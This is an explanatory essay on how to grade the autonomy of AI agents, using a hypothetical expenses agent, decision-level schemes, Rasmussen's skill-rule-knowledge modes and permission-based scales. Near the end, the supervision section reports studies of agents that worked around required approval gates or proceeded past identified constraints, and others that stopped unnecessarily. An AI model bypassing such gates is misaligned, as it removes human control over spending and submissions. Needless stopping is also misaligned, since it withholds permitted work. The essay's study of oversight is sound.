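| How to enter the hotel expense | Executor | Worker | Expense agent |
| Where to look for the missing invoice | Executor | Worker | Receipt agent |
| Which button to use, and where to click | Executor | Browser agent | Browser agent |

If the top agent is called strategic and the next one down tactical, adding agents moves the lower boundary of the tactical level up through most of the table, even though the claim, the website and the decisions stay the same. With two agents, the tactical decisions run from entering the hotel expense down to the position of each click. With three, they run from dividing the work to finding the invoice. With five, they include only how to divide and order the work.

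Counting from the bottom moves the boundary in the other direction. If the lowest agent is operational and the one above it tactical, the tactical decisions in a two-agent system include which payments to claim. In a five-agent system, the only tactical decision is where to look for the invoice. The two ways of counting agree when there are three agents, so such a system can make the levels look more natural than they are.

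"Tactical" could also mean everything between the top and bottom agents. The systems with three and five agents would then have the same tactical decisions, and the system with two agents would have none. The two larger systems match partly by chance, because their top and bottom agents make the same decisions. If the lead agent also divided the work into trips, that decision would become strategic.

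### When three levels are accurate

A three-level description is accurate if an agent's decisions fall into three groups whose time horizons differ much more between groups than within them. Each group should pass the four tests, and events at one level should only occasionally force a change at the level above. Driving meets these conditions reasonably well. A delivery robot might too, if it chooses its delivery round once a morning, its path every few seconds and its wheel speeds many times a second.

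The expense claim fits the three levels poorly. Mistakes in the agent's decisions take anywhere from a second to several weeks to show up, and that range has no two obvious gaps that would separate three levels. Opening one empty email takes seconds but can change the day on which the agent should submit the claim. It is more accurate to describe each handover in such an agent separately, by stating how long the decision lasts, what feedback the planner gets and whether the executor has to comply.

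If people still want to use these three terms for software, they should define them relative to the task a person delegated. Strategic decisions would set the deadline and define what counts as completing the task. Tactical decisions would determine how to complete it, and operational decisions would be the individual actions and corrections. For example, deciding whether a midnight taxi home counts as travel would be strategic, and deciding where to look for the invoice would be tactical. This would be true whether one agent did everything or five shared the work. Chin and colleagues reach the related conclusion that control in general is relative to who is in control and at what level.

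Decisions must be classified as strategic, tactical or operational relative to the person's task, because a subagent's own goal may be very small. If the goal is "get the hotel invoice", the only strategic decision is what counts as an invoice, such as whether a booking confirmation will do. A company that classified decisions relative to that goal could truthfully report that a person approves all the receipt agent's strategic decisions, even if nobody had checked which expenses the system was claiming.

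Defining the levels relative to a system's task makes systems harder to compare. A strategic decision about one employee's expenses may matter less than a tactical decision in a system that runs the whole finance department, so readers learn little from the level unless they also know the task. J3016 largely avoids this difficulty because all the systems it classifies have the same kind of task, driving a vehicle on a road.

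## Do skill-, rule- and knowledge-based behaviour give a better set of layers?

Another way to sort an agent's decisions is by how familiar the situation is. The best-known version, which comes from research on industrial plant operators, distinguishes skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. It helps predict how an agent will go wrong, but it can't replace levels of control, because a decision of any size can be routine or new.

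### Three modes of behaviour

Jens Rasmussen (1983) set out the scheme in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge; Signals, Signs, and Symbols*. According to Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026), he worked at a Danish atomic-energy laboratory, where he had designed a reactor control room and studied how technicians find faults in electronic circuits. He wanted to predict how operators would behave in rare emergencies as well as routine work.

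- **Skill-based behaviour** is practised action that runs without conscious control once a person has formed an intention, as in riding a bicycle. Many such movements are too fast for the senses to correct, so the person relies on an internal picture of how her body and surroundings will move. She usually can't explain how she does it.
- **Rule-based behaviour** applies a stored rule to a situation the person recognises. She may have learned the rule from experience, read it in a manual or worked it out on an earlier occasion. She can usually state the rule, though she may not have the goal in mind while following it.
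- **Knowledge-based behaviour** begins when no rule fits. The person makes her goal explicit, considers different plans and tests them, either by trying them out or by reasoning from a mental model of how the system works.

The modes work together. A person may reason out a plan, use rules to order its steps and rely on skill to carry them out. Rasmussen accepts that the boundary between skills and rules is blurred and depends on training and attention.

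Each mode also uses information differently. A signal is a continuous measurement that guides movement directly. A sign is a cue that triggers a stored action. A symbol stands for something in a person's mental model, so the person can reason with it. Rasmussen's example is a meter that measures the flow through a pipe with a valve. An operator who is holding the flow at a set level treats the needle's deviation as a signal and keeps adjusting. If the valve is closed and the needle still shows some flow, she treats the reading as a sign and follows a rule to recalibrate the meter. If recalibrating makes no difference, she treats the same reading as a symbol and thinks about possible causes, such as a leak.

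This change can be hard to make. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, one operator told the US Congress that he had interpreted a gauge according to the emergency procedure, which covered only accidents the designers had anticipated. Another described how the crew had searched for the right procedure, which nobody had written.

### How each mode goes wrong

The psychologist James Reason based a classification of errors on these modes. As *OntoPret* (2025) summarises it, skill-based errors are slips, in which the person carries out an action wrongly, or lapses, in which her memory fails. Mistakes are faults of planning or judgement and can be rule-based or knowledge-based. Rule-based errors include misclassifying the situation, applying the wrong rule and misremembering the right one, according to Johnson's lecture notes at the University of Glasgow. The table gives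 examples of what an employee might do with her own expense claim.

| Error | Mode | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Skill-based | She types 221.00 when she means 212.00 |
| Lapse | Skill-based | She forgets to attach the invoice |
| Rule-based mistake | Rule-based | She takes a booking confirmation for an invoice and files it as one |
| Knowledge-based mistake | Knowledge-based | She decides that a strange error message means the website is down, when the claim is over a limit |

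Reason treats violations, such as deliberately skipping a required check, separately because they are intentional.

A rule-based mistake can be hard to notice for the person making it. *What happens as a rule?* (Hale and Stoop, 1988) describes an Englishman living in the Netherlands who left a gathering of English-speaking friends late one evening. His car was parked on the left of a one-way street, so he set off on the left, and he stayed there after turning into a two-way street. When a car came towards him, he assumed that its driver was drunk. He took at least 15 seconds to realise his mistake. He steered well throughout, but he was following the wrong country's rule and used that rule to explain away the evidence against it.

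Hale and Stoop suggest that people use a low-level rule if an appropriate one exists, and switch to a higher mode if none exists or a check fails. The Englishman had a rule that seemed appropriate, and it passed every check on the one-way street.

### Familiarity does not depend on scope

Driving researchers later made a grid from Rasmussen's three modes and the three levels of driving. All nine combinations are possible, as the examples below show.

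| | Strategic | Tactical | Operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | A commuter takes her usual route | She turns at a junction she uses every day | An experienced driver stays in lane |
| Rule-based | She takes her other regular route because of a traffic report | She gives way to traffic from the right at an unmarked junction | She brakes earlier because the road is wet |
| Knowledge-based | She finds a way across a strange city after a road closes | She works out how to get past an accident that blocks two lanes | A novice changes gear on his first lesson |

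Rasmussen's definition of skill-based behaviour concerns physical movement, so applying it to a commuter's choice of route stretches it. But that choice can be as automatic as a movement, as when someone who meant to go to the shops on a Saturday sets off towards work.

The same operational task can also change rows. *From managing the car to managing the road* (Klein, Vincent and Isaacson) compared 18 inexperienced drivers with 17 experienced ones. The inexperienced drivers had to work to stay between the lines and to make turns, which become automatic with practice, though driving on ice took longer to become so. In an experiment in *Hierarchical Control and Driving* (Medeiros-Ward, Cooper and Strayer, 2013), driving demanded more attention when gusts of wind made it less predictable. In both cases, the scope and time scale of steering stayed the same.

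Time pressure also affects how people control a task. Erik Hollnagel's rival model ranges from a "scrambled" mode to a "strategic" one, and *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) associates the scrambled mode with having extremely little time. According to *A Novel Skill Modeling Approach* (2025), Hollnagel's "tactical" mode means following known procedures, much like Rasmussen's rules. This is yet another meaning of "tactical". For example, a driver who improvises an overtaking manoeuvre would be tactical in Michon's sense but not in Hollnagel's.

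### Scripts, procedures and fresh reasoning

Suppose the expenses agent has been filing claims for a year. It opens each blank form with a saved script that needs no model. To collect receipts, it follows a written procedure: if the seller's email has no attachment, download the invoice from the seller's website. Then the expenses website rejects the hotel expense with the message "Cost centre closed", which no procedure covers. The agent has to work out what a cost centre is, why one might close and whether it would be right to use another.

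The script is closest to skill-based behaviour, the procedure is rule-based, and the response to the error is knowledge-based. These categories do not correspond to the size of the decisions. A large decision, such as which kinds of payment to claim, may follow a rule that has not changed all year, while a small one, such as how to fill in a redesigned date field, may need fresh reasoning.

Developers use "skill" differently. *SoK* (2026), a survey of reusable skills for agents, defines a skill by the conditions for using it, a policy, stopping conditions and an interface for calling it. This is roughly an option plus an interface. Such a skill can be a program or a file of written instructions. A file of instructions is closer to one of Rasmussen's rules, because the agent has to recognise the situation and choose the right file.

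In *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026), agents given the correct skill for a task nearly always did better than the same models without it, often by a large margin. However, those agents did not have to choose the skill themselves. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) examined 125 failures caused by skills, and only two came from misjudging whether the skill applied. In one of those two, a skill for building applications led an agent to leave out example files that its actual task, maintaining a software library, required. The other 123 involved a mismatch with the agent's computing environment, a faulty implementation or files in the wrong place. Choosing the wrong rule therefore caused few of the failures in this sample, and a suitable procedure could still fail in its details.

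When EchoPath can't find a match for its stored picture of a button, it falls back to a model. This is similar to the mode switch that Hale and Stoop describe. It works because a failed search is easy to detect, but EchoPath would not switch if it found the right picture on the wrong form.

### The scheme applied to machines

Engineers have used Rasmussen's modes to decide which work to automate. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, considered skill-based tasks the easiest to automate, provided that uncertainty was low and the sensors were reliable, and rule-based tasks the next easiest. She saw the modes as a continuum without clear thresholds. Autopilots fit her order well, but current computer-use agents often do not. Strong models can interpret an unfamiliar request, yet they are less dependable at dragging an object across the screen, which most computer users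 do without thinking.

van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, used the scheme to explain failures of automation. Their main example is MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the nose down to prevent a stall. It acted when a sensor reported that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, the autopilot was off and the flaps were retracted. In two fatal crashes the sensor was wrong, and the software kept applying its rule. A person who had seen the same reading while the aircraft climbed normally would have suspected the sensor, because a real stall would not look like that.

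Van Paassen and colleagues concluded that the AI of the time reached only the skill and rule levels, so people had to supply the knowledge-based reasoning. Agents can now do some of this reasoning themselves. When the colours in the dinosaur game inverted, Qwen-UI-Agent changed how its controller detected obstacles, without a stored rule for doing so. The danger that Van Paassen and colleagues describe remains when an agent saves a script and later runs it without checking whether it still fits the situation.

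*OntoPret* applies Reason's categories in the other direction, to help machines interpret what people do. A robot working beside a person may need to respond differently if they skipped a step deliberately than if they forgot it.

### Do the modes fit a language model?

Studies of language-model agents have their own categories of failure, some of which resemble Reason's. In *Aegis* (2025), agents broke an airline's rules for changing reservations, although the underlying model could apply such rules correctly when given them in isolation. The surrounding information seems to have distracted the model, so the failure resembles a lapse.

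Other failures fit less well. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) studied poker agents that had to state their estimates and a decision rule before acting. For an agent based on Claude Haiku, 33.4% of the errors came after it had stated a correct rule and plausible estimates, compared with 8.4% for another model. In one case, the Haiku agent estimated its chance of winning at 0.42, well above the 0.217 at which the rule required a raise, but decided against raising because its hand had "marginal strength". The agent had selected the right rule and had not forgotten it, so this was neither a lapse nor an ordinary rule-based mistake. Calling it a violation would attribute an intention to the model that the evidence does not establish. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sensibly uses "cognitive error" for observable flaws in an agent's behaviour without assuming that it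 thinks like a person.

The modes themselves are harder to transfer to language models. In people, they differ in how much attention an action takes and whether the person can explain it. A language model may use the same computation for routine and novel cases, one pass through its layers for each token. It can write more reasoning for a harder case, but the reasoning may not determine the action. It can also produce an explanation for any action, including one a person would perform automatically.

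The scheme fits the software around the model better than it fits the model itself, because a log can show whether the agent ran a script, opened a skill file or did neither. But the poker agents show that an agent can have a rule in its context and still not follow it.

It is also hard to tell from outside what is new to a model. "Cost centre closed" may be new to everyone at the company but appear in thousands of forum posts in the model's training data. Conversely, an ordinary-looking form may have one unusual rule that is missing from that data. This fits Rasmussen's account, in which whether a reading is a sign or a symbol depends on the observer's expectations, not on the display.

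Rasmussen argued that good performance does not validate a model of human behaviour, and that only tests of its limits and errors can. A tester could apply the same principle to an agent by copying the expenses website and adding a line to the form, without changing its layout, that says amounts must now exclude tax. If the agent enters the full amount as usual, it is treating the form as a familiar cue. If it leaves out the tax, it has at least used the new information, though the test would not show what kind of computation it performed.

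### What this means for supervision

Unfamiliar cases deserve more supervision. Nobody has tested a procedure for them, the agent's past success rate is a poor guide, and a wrong understanding of the problem can affect every later step. A company can't observe whether a case is new to the model, but it can detect that a case is new to its own system when no skill file matches, a script's check has failed, or the website has changed since the last claim. Conventional software could then pause the agent and ask a person.

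The company should not leave that decision to the agent alone. *AgentAbstain* (2026) examines whether agents know when not to act. It describes some agents that identified a constraint and then found reasons to proceed, and others that worked around a required gate. Some also stopped when they should have continued, so asking every agent to be more cautious would not be enough.

Supervising only unusual cases is also demanding. *Human behaviour with automated driving systems* (Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2019) counts the behaviours that a newly licensed driver needs at each SAE level. Between manual driving and Level 2, skills fell from 128 to 114 and rules from 254 to 250, but knowledge-based behaviours rose from 65 to 81. The counts are rough, partly because the skills came from driving-test requirements and the knowledge-based behaviours mainly from advanced courses. A new driver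 may still perform many of the "skills" consciously. Even so, a finance officer who sees only the claims that confuse the agent may similarly face harder decisions with less routine practice to prepare her.

How familiar an action is doesn't show how much is at stake. Clicking "Submit" is routine, for example, but binding. A saved script with the wrong tax rate could repeat the error in every claim without ever encountering an unfamiliar situation. Van Paassen and colleagues would let automation act alone only if little is at stake, or if its surroundings are predictable and it is reliable enough to make the risk acceptable. By that test, the company could let the script open the form unsupervised but require approval before the agent submits a claim, even if the agent has submitted hundreds before.

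## Can an agent's autonomy level be read from its architecture?

An agent's architecture cannot define its autonomy level, because the same modules can work under very different amounts of human control. It can provide evidence of the level, especially where software enforces a limit, such as blocking a claim until an employee approves it. Most published scales grade what a system does and what people still have to do. Two schemes sort decisions into layers, but they also depend on who has authority at each layer.

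### Two ways to grade an agent

Suppose an auditor has to grade the expenses agent before the company starts using it. A simple architecture-anchored scale might have three levels:

1. The system has an executor module.
2. It also has a planner module.
3. It also has a module that chooses goals.

The auditor could apply this scale by reading the code before the agent handles anyone's money, and a second auditor would probably reach the same answer. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, accept that inspecting code costs less and is less risky than running an agent, so it can serve as a preliminary check. The handoff from planner to executor is also a convenient point for human approval, because reading a plan takes much less time than watching the executor make two hundred clicks.

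Some older scales are close to this approach. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) describes a ten-level scale for robots by Beer and colleagues that focuses on how a person and a robot share sensing, planning and acting. However, the scale describes how to divide the work between them, and a robot could do all three with one model.

With a functional scale, the auditor would instead ask who chooses the payments, who can reject the claim and who answers for a mistake. The answers can stay the same when engineers rebuild the software, and a developer can't change the level by renaming the planner "assistant" or merging it with the executor. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Separating Capability from Permission* that levels tied to architectural details may become obsolete or misleading as techniques change, and recommend basing levels on observable behaviour and decision-making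 authority.

### Technology neutrality in law

The EU's AI Act takes a technology-neutral approach to autonomy, applying to what a system does regardless of how engineers build it. Its definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers machine-based systems that work with "varying levels of autonomy" and infer from their input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence their surroundings. According to *Recital 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lawmakers wanted a clear definition that left room for rapid technical change.

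The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) tie the definition's autonomy wording to a system's ability to interact with its environment, not to a particular technique or model architecture. Autonomy depends on how far the system can work without human involvement or intervention. A system has some autonomy if it can produce an output that no person manually controlled or exactly specified. An expenses agent would meet this condition with or without a planner module. The definition sets only a minimum and has no numbered levels.

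Under the Act, how a system is built helps to determine whether it counts as AI, but not how autonomous it is. The system must be able to infer, and the Commission's guidelines list machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based methods as techniques that enable this. The definition excludes software that automatically carries out operations using only rules written by people. A hierarchical task network planner might qualify as AI, because the Commission's list includes symbolic reasoning and search, but a fixed script that opens a blank form probably would not. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

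The driving standard J3016 is voluntary, but it is partly meant to help lawmakers and regulators. An early summary from SAE International describes its levels as based on "functional aspects of technology". The manufacturer normally assigns the level, based on what it designed the feature to do. A Level 4 feature is still Level 4 in a test vehicle with a safety driver, and a Level 5 feature does not drop to Level 4 because it fails on one road. SAE International accepts that no practical set of tests can conclusively verify a level.

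Functional definitions of autonomy still apply after a system is redesigned, but they may depend on the manufacturer's word. A vendor of expenses software could call its agent "supervised" because the manual tells employees to check each claim, even if hardly anyone does. An auditor needs a way to check such a description, and examining the architecture is one option.

### Scales based on roles and permissions

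Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Their five levels correspond to five roles for the user. To show that autonomy is a design choice, they keep the model, tools, computer and request the same at every level. The request is for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy.

| Level | User's role | What happens to the plan |
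|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work and asks the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and takes on some of the tasks |
| 3 | Consultant | The user comments on the plan, and the agent rewrites it |
| 4 | Approver | The agent shows the plan but asks only for things such as passwords and approval of consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent plans and acts alone, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off |

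The agent writes a plan at every level except the first, so the presence of a planner cannot distinguish the other four.

Feng and colleagues count another AI agent as a possible user, which could mislead an auditor who applies their scale. In an orchestrator–worker system, a worker that waits for the orchestrator's every command could be at Level 1 even if no person is involved. To learn how much control people have, the auditor has to grade the whole system with a person as the user.

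*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) keeps these five levels and adds a separate scale for agency, meaning what the agent can perceive and affect. The five levels of agency are working only with supplied text, using safe local tools, having read-only access, making changes that are easy to undo, and making changes that are costly to undo. Saving a draft claim would be at the fourth level of agency, and submitting it would be at the fifth.

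Safin and Balta treat the agent's architecture as a separate design choice that affects what the agent can achieve. They move a system along the autonomy scale by adding or removing checkpoints, which are fixed pauses for a person. Another of their methods changes the modules by giving a person's subtask to a new subagent, which raises autonomy because it removes a person from the process. Giving the new subagent another agent's subtask would also change the modules, but not the person's role.

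Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil rate what an agent can do (capability levels C1 to C5) separately from what a company allows it to do (permission levels A1 to A5). At A3, agents carry out tasks under supervision, and their actions must be approved, reversible or safeguarded. At A4, people set goals and limits but don't approve individual actions. At A5, they set policies and the agent makes the decisions.

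A company using this framework first assesses the agent's capability, which sets the highest permission it could consider. It then lowers the permission until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, it must redesign the system. An agent with an excellent planner might therefore have high capability and low permission. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

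### Scales based on the work

Permission to work alone is a poor guide to the difficulty of an agent's job, which may involve one train ticket or the accounts of a multinational company. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) therefore measures three things: the complexity of the mission, the complexity of the environment and the system's independence from people. NIST developed this separate scale after 4D/RCS, its layered vehicle architecture. Participants in the project first called its central concept "levels of autonomy" but later renamed it "contextual autonomous capability".

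*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* rates robots by how much responsibility people can trust them to carry alone, regardless of their body, field of work or implementation. Its four levels also suit a software agent that handles expenses.

| Level | Robot | Equivalent for expenses |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | Picks up a cup and checks that it has it | Enters one expense and checks the result |
| Task | Makes and serves coffee | Completes one employee's claim |
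| Workflow | Prepares breakfast for four | Coordinates a department's claims at the end of the month |
| Role | Manages breakfast every day as household plans change | Looks after the company's expenses until someone ends the arrangement |

Reliability matters as well as scope. The paper notes that an automated materials laboratory ran for 17 days, but that a long run does not by itself show that a system can hold a role. The paper also found no report of a robot holding a role in an unstructured environment without human repairs. Because this scale depends on demonstrated performance, an auditor could not assign a level from the permissions alone, still less from a list of modules.

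### Schemes that separate the layers

*Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) has separate scales for tactical and strategic autonomy. It uses the terms in a military sense, so everything a single satellite or ground station does is tactical, including planning its own mission, while strategic autonomy concerns the commander's wider campaign. A satellite could therefore be at Level 5 on the tactical scale even if people make every strategic decision.

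Within each scale, the levels depend on authority. A Level 3 spacecraft can respond to its own faults without permission, but people on the ground must approve its mission plans. At Level 4, it carries out those plans and reports the results. The same software could write the same plan at both levels.

Baker and Phillips also consider groups of spacecraft, which may plan centrally, share the planning among themselves or combine the two. They conclude that none of these arrangements requires a change to the levels. A group's level depends on how much it does in space compared with how much human operators do on the ground.

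*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposed system for Brazil's armed forces with different permissions for different kinds of military work. An orchestrator divides requests among specialised agents, and a person must approve any recommendation that would affect operational systems or weapons.

| Type of work | What the agents may do |
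|---|---|
| Administrative | Search and combine non-sensitive data, and write reports |
| Strategic | Produce analyses and scenarios, while senior officers and the defence ministry decide |
| Operational | Propose courses of action for the commander to approve |
| Tactical | Give immediate alerts and suggestions, while people directly control any effect on weapons |

The same basic architecture serves all four. The permissions do not rise steadily as decisions get smaller, because tactical decisions may concern weapons. The design is a proposal with no prototype, so there is no evidence of how well its approval rules would work.

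Both schemes make a good case for grading each layer of decisions separately, because a single grade would not distinguish an agent that chooses its own goals from one that chooses only the steps. But the layers are kinds of decisions, and one module could make several kinds.

### Three expenses agents with the same permissions

Suppose the company is choosing between three versions of the expenses agent. The first is a language model that reasons and calls tools in a single loop. The second has a planner and a separate executor. The third is an end-to-end model that maps screenshots directly to clicks.

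All three have the same permissions. The employee asks for a claim, and the agent chooses the payments, collects the receipts and saves a draft. It may show her a plan but does not wait for comments. The website will not accept the claim until she approves the finished draft, and she can stop the agent at any time.

| Version | Level by modules | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Permission (Zheng and colleagues) |
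|---|---|---|---|
| Single loop | 1, no planner module | Approver | A3 |
| Planner with executor | 2 | Approver | A3 |
| End-to-end model | 1, no planner module | Approver | A3 |

The auditor who counts modules gives the planner–executor version a higher level, although all three agents choose the payments and need the same approval. If the company removed the approval step, all three agents would rise in functional level without changing in module level.

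A supporter of the architectural approach could argue that the single models should count as Level 2 because they also plan. That would correct the table, but the auditor would then be grading whether a system plans, not how it is built, because these systems have no separate planner module. She could look for one inside the neural network, but researchers have not yet found a distinct part of such a model that makes plans for another part to carry out.

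The choice of scale could also affect what developers build. If Level 2 agents faced stricter rules, a developer could avoid those rules by merging the planner and executor into one model. The agent would have the same authority as before, but auditors would no longer have a readable plan.

The functional verdicts could still differ for other reasons. If the end-to-end model made many more mistakes, it might not reach the task level on the ladder of delegable work, and the company might then lower the model's permission. The model's performance and the resulting risk would justify the different treatment.

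### The same modules with a different approver

The planner–executor version can operate at most of the levels on Feng and colleagues' scale without any change to its modules. If the employee edits the plan and does some of the steps herself, she is a collaborator. If she comments and the planner rewrites the plan, she is a consultant. Under the company's current rules, she is an approver. If the company let the agent submit claims and she could intervene only with an off switch, she would be an observer.

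An auditor who counts modules would assign Level 2 in each case. She could improve the scale by counting only the modules in use, which would drop an agent to Level 1 if its user writes every plan. But she would then need to know who does the planning, much as an engineer looking at 4D/RCS would need to know which nodes people have filled.

Suppose the company then has a second language model approve plans instead of a person. The executor still waits for an approved plan and the diagram still has an approval step, but no person sees the claim before the agent submits it. An auditor who checked only for an approval step would miss the change.

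### Altering or removing the plan

If a vendor cites plan approval as a form of human control, an assessor should change one choice in the plan, such as whether to claim the train, and check that the agent's behaviour changes accordingly. She should also run the original plan several times, because the agent's choices may vary by chance.

She can also remove the plan altogether, but this only tests whether the agent needs a plan for this task. An agent that does equally well without one might still follow a plan that specified something else.

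One objection is that a sensible executor should reject some changes. If the altered plan lists the hotel as a meal, an executor that corrects the category may be catching an error rather than ignoring plans in general. The assessor can reduce this problem by swapping one reasonable option for another, such as claiming the train fare now or next month.

A small test can also miss rare departures. If the agent follows the altered plan in all 20 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its departure rate is still 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 trials with no departures, and the result would apply only to similar tasks. An end-to-end agent has no separate plan, so the assessor would have to edit its written reasoning, which may not determine its actions.

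### Listing the executor's choices

An assessor can compare the plan with a record of what the agent did and list every choice the plan left open. For the hotel expense, these might include the category, the exchange rate, whether to include breakfast and what to do about a missing invoice. She can then check who made each choice and whether anyone could have corrected it before the claim was submitted.

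A list of an executor's choices has no natural end, because every click includes a choice of exactly where to click. A long list also does not mean high autonomy, since an executor that chooses a thousand pointer positions may have less power than one that decides whether to submit. It would be more useful to list only choices that could spend money, disclose information, delete something or commit a person to a statement.

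Even a careful list may miss choices that the log doesn't record. For example, an agent that never looks for a taxi receipt has effectively left the taxi out of the claim. The assessor could find such omissions by comparing the claim with the card statement. She would also need to test unusual cases, such as a website that is down, because the executor may have choices there that never come up in a routine claim.

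### Recording who can set, approve and stop goals

The assessor should record who has the authority to give the agent a goal, to approve or change it, and to stop the work, because this is the most direct evidence of autonomy. She should also check whether software enforces each rule. For example, she could try to submit a draft without approval, or press "stop" halfway through and see whether a worker continues.

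A person with formal authority over an agent may not exercise it in practice. Feng and colleagues warn that a user who has lost interest may approve everything without thinking. To test for this, an assessor could plant a few wrong amounts in test claims and count how many the approver catches. Braga and colleagues propose measuring how often people override recommendations and how long they take to approve them. However, a low override rate could mean either that people aren't checking or that the agent is usually right.

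A working stop button may also be useless if the agent submits the claim before anyone can press it. The record can become outdated, since a customer might remove an approval step the day after the assessment. The assessor therefore has to name the version and settings she tested, and the company has to tell her when they change.

### Can one test measure the level?

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" that would determine an agent's level directly. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it reaches the required success rate, the evaluator assigns Level 5. If it does not, a user gives it approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until it succeeds, and the evaluator assigns a level based on how much help it needed.

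This procedure measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, which can differ from how much independence it has. An incompetent agent that submits wrong claims without consulting anyone would fail the first round and get a lower level. A capable agent that normally asks for advice, but continues if nobody answers, could be placed at Level 5. Assisted evaluation is therefore more useful for deciding how much supervision an agent needs than for measuring how much it has.

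Feng and colleagues also suggest that an independent body could issue certificates stating the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it interacts with users, and the body would run its own tests. A change to the agent's model, prompts, tools or environment could invalidate the certificate, because it might change how the agent behaves. Architecture would therefore help determine when an agent needs reassessment, even though it would not determine the agent's level.

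### What architecture can establish

Some facts about how a system is built are stronger evidence of an agent's autonomy level than any number of test runs. If a company's server accepts a claim only with the employee's own signature, and the agent cannot produce one, then the agent cannot submit a claim by itself, whether it has a planner, five subagents or one end-to-end model. An auditor still has to check for other routes, such as a saved password that gives the agent the employee's access.

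Architectural limits can cap an agent's autonomy, but the agent may operate far below that cap. The presence of a planner module is even weaker evidence of the agent's level, because the planner may be idle, the executor may not follow its plans, or a person may rewrite them all. An assessor can use the modules to decide what to inspect and test, but the level should depend on which decisions the agent makes and who can approve or stop them.
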